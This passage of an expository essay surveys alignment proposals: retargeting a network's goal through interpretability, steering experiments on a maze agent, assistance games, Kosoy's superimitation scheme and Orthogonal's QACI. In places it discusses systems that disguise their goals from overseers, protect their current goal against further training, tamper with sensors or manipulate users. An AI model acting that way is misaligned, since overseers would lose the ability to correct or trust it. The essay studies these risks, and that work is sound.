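| A goal in words | An instruction | It understands the instruction, and nothing it learnt earlier overrides it | A misreading, or an old habit that persists despite the instruction |

Some of the failures in the last three rows would be easier to notice than those of reward training. If researchers edit what they believe is the target and the mouse still walks to the corner, they know at once that they were wrong. The CoinRun agent's failure was not visible until somebody moved the coin. But if researchers write in "yellow things" by mistake and every yellow thing in the test mazes is cheese, the tests will not reveal the mistake, just as with reward training.

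### Whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah, whose group had studied goal misgeneralisation, made the most detailed objections in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He regards general-purpose search as a very specific guess about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. Search also takes a lot of computation, so a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever proposed those plans.

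Suppose training rewarded the mouse only for reaching the corner, so the part that proposes routes finds a good route to the cheese only once in a million tries. If the mouse compares ten routes before each journey, the chance that at least one leads to the cheese is about 1 in 100,000. Even if its designers change its target to the cheese, it will almost always be choosing among routes to the corner. If it compares a million routes, the chance that at least one leads to the cheese rises to about 63 per cent.

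Wentworth replied that good search methods produce their own shortcuts for each new target. A mouse can ignore the walls and calculate the straight-line distance from each square to its destination, then try the closest squares first. This works equally well for the corner and the cheese, because the shortcut depends on the maze, not the goal. He also cited a colleague who, within two years, had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Somebody who can do all that must have a search process that accepts new targets, although Wentworth thinks most people act from habit most of the time.

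By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way, with one search process that calls itself on subproblems. He still expected real systems to depend much more on what they had learnt in particular domains.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with extensive specialised knowledge about winning. If somebody retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its evaluations of positions would be useless, and it would probably have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. A retargeted AI system might likewise pursue its new goal less effectively than competing systems pursue theirs. How much this matters depends on how strong the competition is, since a weaker system with the right goal could be good enough if nobody is running a stronger one with the wrong goal.

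The objection is strong against specialised systems and weaker against general ones, which have to cope with unfamiliar tasks anyway. But even a general system would need practice, and therefore further training, to become good at its new goal.

### What partial tools are good for

Shah also argued that retargeting requires nearly complete success at reading a network, whereas some methods of supervision improve with every bit of progress. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the available tools could show only that certain neurons are active, one debater could give the judge important information by pointing out that the other is thinking about how to make pathogens. The same tools would not help a researcher write a new target into the network, because that requires knowing where the network stores its target and how it encodes it.

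A partial answer is that reading a target is useful even when nobody can change it. Someone who saw that a half-trained network was learning to aim for the corner could stop, alter the training and start again, which would be expensive but would not require editing the network. Other commenters raised the possibility that a system might disguise its goal, and suggested watching it from the start of training, before it could do so. These replies defend the first half of Wentworth's method, finding the target, but do not answer Shah's objection to the second half, editing it.

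### When the target is slightly wrong

Any target that researchers write into a network will be an approximation. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even where a network has concepts corresponding to what people care about, those concepts may be very fuzzy. Wentworth maintains in his 2023 plan that approximation by itself is harmless. Let U be what we really want and u the goal we managed to write, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the plan that u ranks highest and y is the plan that U ranks highest, then

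U(x) ≥ u(x) − ε ≥ u(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because u and U differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because x is the best plan according to u. If the error is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect optimiser of the wrong goal loses at most 0.1.

The condition has to hold for every plan the system can consider, including very strange ones. Suppose the written goal scores one plan in a million far too highly, such as a way of arranging pictures of cheese, and is accurate for the rest. A system that compares ten plans will almost certainly not find such a plan, but one that compares a million has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for the mouse's routes, so a search powerful enough to find its own way to a new target can also find flaws in the description of that target.

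Wentworth believes some definitions have no such flaws, and his example is mutual information. An engineer who wants a device to leak nothing by radio might require that the signal have zero correlation with the data inside, but such a signal can still leak information. If the data are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is their square, the correlation is zero, yet the signal reveals whether the data were 0, which is 0.92 bits of information. If the engineer requires zero mutual information instead, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the data from the signal, however clever they are. The example shows that such definitions exist, but nobody has one for "what the user intends", and until somebody does, the inequality offers little reassurance about strong optimisers.

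### The maze network's cheese channels

In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues ran the first experiments on changing a network's target. They used the maze-solving mouse that had trained with its cheese in the top right block of squares. The mouse's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each layer contains many channels, which are grids of activations where each position corresponds to a part of the picture. About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was.

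They then set one of the network's tens of thousands of activations, located in one of these channels, to +5.5 without changing the picture. The mouse tended to go to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position. This worked reliably for places in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. The researchers also recorded a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese.

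In a follow-up, Turner calculated a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse there in a range of mazes, and he could combine it with the cheese vector to strengthen one attraction while weakening the other.

This edit may not have changed the mouse's goal. The channels encode where the cheese is, so the edit may only have given the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location. Someone who drives across town because they were lied to about where a party is still wants to go to the party. On this reading, the researchers changed the contents of the map but not the target slot, if there was one. The difference doesn't matter for moving the mouse around, but it would matter for making the mouse seek water instead of cheese, because setting an activation in a cheese channel can only specify another place.

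Subtracting the cheese vector comes closer to changing what the mouse pursues, though it too might work by hiding the cheese. The edits gave only partial control, because the mouse was still drawn to the corner. A convolutional network of this kind probably doesn't search through routes, so the experiment suggests that some redirection is possible even when Wentworth's second assumption fails.

### Testing the idea directly

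*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study from June 2025, tested retargeting on a small agent in an open-ended game world. Linear probes trained to find information about goals in the agent's activations did no better than a baseline that used only what the agent could see. The study concludes that the agent does not represent explicit goals. This is a little stronger than the test supports, because linear probes can miss information in a more complicated form. Attempts to control the agent by editing its goals had little success. A version on the researcher's own site, *Searching for Goals*, describes the agent as having goal-dependent reflexes that can be partly redirected, but no long-term reasoning to retarget.

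Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on different rewards, while altering as few weights as possible, and then put the altered weights into the original. Replacing 500 to 50,000 of the original's 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for it to match the copy's performance on the new objective.

A small part of this network determined which reward it pursued, which is encouraging for efforts to locate goals in small parts of a network. But the transplant still depends on reward training, because the researcher found the new weights by training a copy of the network with rewards. If the copy learned something other than the intended goal, the transplant would carry over that error.

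### How reliably steering works

Activation steering means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. In results from 2025 and 2026, it gave near-perfect control of the Sokoban agent's route, but patching a single layer gave no control of GPT-OSS-20B's moves. Control over the rhymes of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma-3-27B fell between these extremes.

Steering seems to work best when a network is small, does one task and stores the relevant information in an obvious place, such as the activations for one square of a board. Larger models can store the same information in several places, so if only one copy is edited, the others may still determine the model's behavior. An edit that works in one model also may not work in another. The edit that changed Gemma's rhymes had almost no effect in other models.

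These experiments mostly measured single outputs or short episodes, but a goal has to guide a system through a long series of decisions. If an edit produced the intended choice 90 per cent of the time, and each choice were independent, an agent would get through 20 choices without a lapse only 12 per cent of the time. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a mouse's wrong turn, since deleted files often can't be recovered.

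### Whether an inserted goal would last

An edit to a system's activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it, because the weights stay the same. To give the system a lasting goal, researchers have to change its weights, though further training can change them again.

Whether a new goal lasts through further training depends partly on the rewards. Suppose researchers have made the mouse pursue cheese, but its trainer still rewards it for reaching the corner. In mazes where the cheese is in the corner, pursuing cheese earns full reward, so the rewards don't discourage it. In other mazes, the mouse is rewarded only when it happens to reach the corner, and training reinforces whatever led it there. Brown and Young's agents kept goals from their first stage of training through a second stage that didn't reward those goals. But training had produced those goals, and an inserted goal might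 be less firmly established.

Under Byrnes's plan, later learning could erase the values that designers set. In a simple learning rule, each experience moves the value of a concept a tenth of the way towards the reward that followed. If the designers set the value of cheese to 1 and cheese then brings no reward, its value after 20 pieces will be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. They could prevent this by freezing the value function, but then the system could not learn to value anything new, such as a better way to recharge its batteries. In his review of 2025, Byrnes lists the clash with continuous learning among his top concerns about the plan and says he is still confused about whether planted desires would last.

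The goal can also change while its place in the network stays the same. Herd notes that the working meaning of a representation shifts if any part of the network continues to learn. A pattern that stood for cheese in January might respond to anything yellow by June, and the goal would still point to that pattern. A change in the system's ontology, such as learning that some cheese is plastic, could have the same effect even without a training error.

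A more hopeful commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that a sufficiently capable system would protect its own goal, so researchers need only get the goal right before the system becomes that capable. This resembles Hibbard's proof that an agent will reject changes that are worse according to its current utility function. But the proof assumes that nothing outside the agent can alter its program, and developers do alter it when they continue training. A system that found a way to protect its goal would also protect a wrong one.

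Wentworth's suggestion of retargeting the system repeatedly during training would deal with gradual drift if the researchers' tools could still read the network each time and the system let them use the tools. Herd therefore expects developers to keep direct control of their systems and choose less ambitious goals. He prefers the goal "do what I mean, and check with me", which does not have to describe people's values perfectly, because a person can correct the system when its concepts have changed.

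## Defining the goal by reference to a human

"Do what I mean" is a goal that refers to a person and leaves the system to find out what that person wants. Several researchers have tried to make this kind of goal exact. They define the AI system's goal as "whatever this human's goal is" and use a theory of agency to work out what that means, rather than looking inside a network for a concept such as cheese or consent. If this succeeds, nobody has to write out human values or translate them into the system's concepts. But the definition has to pick out the right human and turn facts about her into a goal.

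### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that coffee is rewarding. If it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward, which it has to learn about.

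"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, with two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. It is drawn at random at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the human's action and b is the robot's. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot about θ and the robot benefits from learning about it, although the designer hasn't rewarded either activity.

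In their example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose its user wants only one of the two products, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the one the user wants.

| Robot's plan | Value if she wants paperclips | Value if she wants staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Make 90 staples | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
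| Ask, then make 90 of what she wants | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Asking is worth 40 items to the robot, so it should ask unless doing so would lose more than 40 items. If it were already 95 per cent sure that she wanted paperclips, it could expect 85.5 items without asking, and the question would be worth only 4.5. A robot that was certain would have no reason to ask. If she wants drawing pins, which θ cannot represent, asking about paperclips and staples will never reveal it.

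In the original example, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can't answer questions, but she makes two items herself while the robot watches. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead made one of each, worth 1, a robot that understood the hint would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

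Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that the best behaviour for someone acting alone isn't always the best way to teach. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods assume people behave as if nobody were learning from them. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot also did better after a demonstration designed to teach than after an expert one.

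The best joint strategy requires both players to follow the same plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to do this. For example, if the user made one of each only because she had run out of wire, the robot would still take it as a hint about what she wants.

### Finding the user in the physical world

In an assistance game, the designer decides which player is the human and what counts as her action, but a real system gets only signals from its sensors. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks what would happen if we attached sensors to a person's muscles and told an AI system to learn from her movements. The system might take the sensors, not the muscles, to be the source of its goal. It could then give itself an easier goal by tampering with the sensors, much as the mouse covered its detector with a picture of cheese.

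Kosoy proposes treating the user as a program. Her measure of goal-directedness, which favours short goals that are hard to achieve, would assign a utility function to that program. To find the program, she relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she and Alexander Appel developed to determine which programs the universe is running.

"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the agent represents its beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability for each event, but an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions, and it judges a policy by the lowest expected payoff under any of them. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, it values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.4, and the same bet on tails at 0.4 as well. This suits an agent that is too small to describe its whole world exactly.

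"Physicalism" means that the agent doesn't give itself a special place in the universe. AIXI, by contrast, looks for simple rules that predict its own observations. Kosoy points out that the laws of physics are simple when they describe particles and fields, but would be very complicated as rules for the colours of points on someone's retina. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* therefore uses hypotheses about physical states and computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe carries out.

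Roughly, the universe is running a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. A calculator's display would be different if 7 × 8 had a different answer, but a stone next to it would look the same. With ordinary Bayesian beliefs, nearly every program passes this test, so the theory needs infra-Bayesian beliefs.

A program determines what the user would do in every situation, including those that never arise. This program was running before anyone switched on the AI system. If the system later drugs the user or rewires its own camera, that doesn't change which program was running earlier, so the system can't give itself an easier goal this way.

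### From PreDCA to superimitation

Kosoy's first version of the scheme was called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI system from existing. This includes the engineer who switched it on, but also her cat, which could have chewed through the cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded Earth. The system would have to classify the precursors to identify the humans, then pursue some combination of the humans' utility functions. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

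The 2023 version, Physicalist Superimitation, relies more on cause and effect. (Kosoy has since renamed it Computational Superimitation, or COSI.) To superimitate an agent is to pursue its goals much better than it does. The AI system starts in a room with one user, who sees everything it outputs and whom it watches through a camera. In its early history, each of them therefore affects the other more quickly and directly than the system and any other agent do. For each hypothesis about the universe, the system would:

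1. find all the agents among the programs that are running;
2. identify the user by this close causal loop;
3. discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
4. infer a utility function from the user's program as it was before the system began to influence her.

The system then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses. Suppose the office robot assigns probability 0.5 to hypotheses in which its user wants paperclips, 0.3 to those in which she wants staples, and 0.2 to those with no identifiable user. Making 90 paperclips has an expected utility of 45, making 50 of each has 40, and making 90 staples has 27, so the robot makes paperclips.

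The result of this calculation depends on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. If we multiplied the staple-lover's utilities by ten, 90 staples would score 270 and win. Kosoy suspects that simple averaging isn't the best method and proposes adding a step of Nash bargaining, in which the system starts from the policy chosen by averaging and maximises a product of the possible users' gains over it. Multiplying one user's utilities by ten doesn't change the result of bargaining from a given starting policy. But it can change the starting policy, here from 90 paperclips to 90 staples, so the arbitrary scale may still matter.

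### Theorems and conjectures

Kosoy describes the scheme as a whole as informal and fairly speculative. Its parts are at different stages.

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| The bridge transform | Defined, with proofs of its mathematical properties |
| The measure of goal-directedness | Tentatively defined, with some simple properties established |
| A strongly goal-directed program has essentially one utility function | Conjecture; the original version is false |
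| The AI system and its user will reach similar beliefs | Informal conjecture |
| The AI system will pursue the user's goal | No theorem; depends on the parts above |

The conjecture about beliefs addresses a strange kind of failure. An AI system might conclude that it is living in a simulation whose operator will reward certain actions. This belief could then control its behaviour even if its utility function was correct. Kosoy argues that AIXI-like agents are vulnerable because each one treats its own viewpoint as special. If Alice has much more influence on the world than Bob, she has more reason to suspect that someone is simulating her, so the two may reach very different conclusions from similar evidence.

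Physicalist agents should disagree less. Anyone who simulates Alice's view of the world in detail must also simulate Bob, because she can see him. Alice and Bob should therefore assign about the same probability to Bob being in that simulation. If this reasoning holds for an AI system and its user, the system won't adopt a bizarre belief that the user would reject on the same evidence. Kosoy acknowledges that a crude copy of the user might be enough to fool the system, and suggests that the test for users could accept crude copies too. The argument also requires the user to be a physicalist agent, and Kosoy is unsure whether people are.

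For several years, the theory's "monotonicity principle" was another serious problem. It prevented an agent from valuing the absence of a computation, so the theory couldn't represent the preference that nobody should run a simulation of torture. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement and, according to Kosoy, seem to solve the problem.

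Work on the wider programme continues. The recent papers Kosoy lists are mostly about learning theory, including one on learners that can give several answers when unsure. These papers may provide foundations for the scheme, but they don't prove its central conjectures.

### A goal made of mathematics

Orthogonal, a research organisation founded to work on agent foundations, argues that a goal which points to a concept inside an AI system's world model will break when the model changes, as the diamond maximiser's goal did when the maximiser discovered nuclear physics. A goal made only of mathematics should survive, because mathematical facts such as the thousandth digit of π stay the same however much physics the system learns. Orthogonal calls this approach formal-goal alignment. The first task is to write a goal that would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to act well, and the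 second is to build a system with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough.

Orthogonal's main candidate is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"). Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives the reasons for it, and Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics.

Suppose that before the AI system exists, a woman called Ada receives a computer file containing a question. She thinks about it for a week and saves her answer in a second file. The system's goal depends on what she would have written if the first file had contained a different question, such as "What utility function should the system maximise?" A mathematical formula for this goal must meet four requirements.

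1. It finds the first file in a mathematical description of the world, using the exact data that the file contained.
2. It separates this file from everything else in the world.
3. It puts the new question in the file's place and works out what happens next.
4. It extracts Ada's new answer in the same way that would have extracted her real one.

There are countless methods of picking a file out of a description of the world, and most would return garbage once the question changed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expresses the hope that the methods that work will agree often enough to stand out. For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the methods, weighted by simplicity, return Ada's real answer, and the rest return random strings of 1,000 bits. With so many possible strings, no wrong answer would come close to 1 per cent, so the system would use hers. But the errors may not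 be random. If 2 per cent of the methods found a copy of the file on a mail server that replaces long messages with "message too long", the system would take that message as its instruction.

Ada can take more than one week to settle everything, because her answer can be a program that asks her further questions, each with its own hypothetical week. A chain of 5,200 questions would give her a century to think, although only one week actually took place. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* includes posts on using QACI for this kind of long reflection.

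### Picking out the right human

Assistance games leave this problem to the designer, who has to connect the right person to the right input. Kosoy proposes identifying the user through a causal loop, but this works only if the room contains no other agent. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a scientist fails to notice an insect in his teleportation machine. QACI looks for a particular file, so it needs no definition of a human. But this makes its user whoever or whatever would have written the answer, even if an intruder had taken Ada's place.

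All three proposals start with one person. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader" and speculates that the AI system itself might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. Nayebi proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that with enough agents or objectives, reaching approximate agreement involves overhead that no amount of computing power or rationality can remove, which limits how easy the extension to groups can be.

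### A human with inconsistent preferences

In the original assistance game, θ is fixed and the best strategy assumes a rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption of rationality. But the robot still needs to know how its user's choices depend on what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from observation alone.

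Kosoy replies that people change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational, which suggests that the irrationality isn't part of what they value. She also argues that asking whether an AI system is good for us only makes sense if we have fairly well-defined values. The definition need not be exact, just as astronomers can talk about the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to consist of several conflicting agents, those agents might still cooperate well enough to act as one, and if they don't, she would extend the theory.

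This is convincing for mistakes that people disown, such as paying more for chocolate because of their social security number, but less so for conflicts that remain after careful thought, as they might for the person who discovers that there are no ghosts. Kosoy points out a related difficulty with her own measure. It can presumably identify a utility function precisely only if the user is already extremely good at achieving it, and such a user would need no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the system's greater ability. Her best answer so far is to give the system much more computing power than the user has, but no one has proved that this would be enough.

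QACI leaves Ada to resolve the conflict, and she can think about it for as long as she likes, but her conclusion may still depend on which question she answered first.

### A human whom somebody has manipulated

In an assistance game, a robot gains nothing by manipulating its user, because its reward depends on her true preferences θ, which never change. Real preferences do change, so the model leaves out the problem of an AI system changing them. Kosoy and Orthogonal address this problem by defining the goal in terms of the past. Manipulating the user tomorrow can't change the program she was running yesterday or the answer Ada would have given last year.

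A cut-off date does not protect against earlier manipulation by a cult, an advertiser or another AI system. Kosoy's definition of alignment helps with some of these cases. An aligned system starts from the user's initial beliefs, updates them on all the evidence it has, and maximises the user's utility function. If an advertiser had convinced the user that smoking was harmless, the system would correct the mistake, provided that the measure classified it as a belief and not a value. If a cult had changed the user's values, the system would serve the new ones.

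With a century to think, Ada might realise that somebody had deceived her. She might also go wrong, since each week's answer shapes the next question. If each week carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious mistake that she never corrected, her chance of avoiding any such mistake over the century's 5,200 weeks would be about 0.5 per cent.

### A version that a computer could run

Only assistance games have reached this stage. In the original method, a strategy specifies what the human should do for every possible θ, so with three actions and ten possible values there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to consider. Because the human knows her own θ, Malik and colleagues can work out her best action for each value separately, which takes about 30 comparisons for each robot action. They prove that this shortcut doesn't make the solution worse. It allowed them to solve larger problems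 than before, though these were still far simpler than those in everyday life.

Kosoy's measure uses the length of the shortest program that produces something, which no algorithm can calculate in general. She replies that the scheme specifies what to maximise and isn't itself an algorithm. Some learning algorithms get close to the best possible behaviour in small environments without tracking every hypothesis, and she hopes something similar will work here. In 2023 the scheme was an informal model. She plans to develop it into a toy model, then into one that people could implement under very favourable conditions, such as a century without other AI development. She hopes eventually to build a superintelligence based on the scheme, after developing the theory much further and testing scaled-down versions.

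Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details of QACI, but evaluating the formula exactly would require simulating whole worlds. Orthogonal therefore expects a real system to reason about the formula's value without computing it, and doubts that such a system will be ready in time. It puts its plan's chance of success below 50 per cent, and perhaps below 10.

A system with limited computing power would have to estimate what Ada would have said from its information about her. To do that, it would need to match the person who answers the question in the formula to the Ada in its world model. Changes to the world model could disrupt that match or worsen the estimate, even though the formula stayed the same. The formal goal would then depend on the kind of translation that Orthogonal wanted to avoid.
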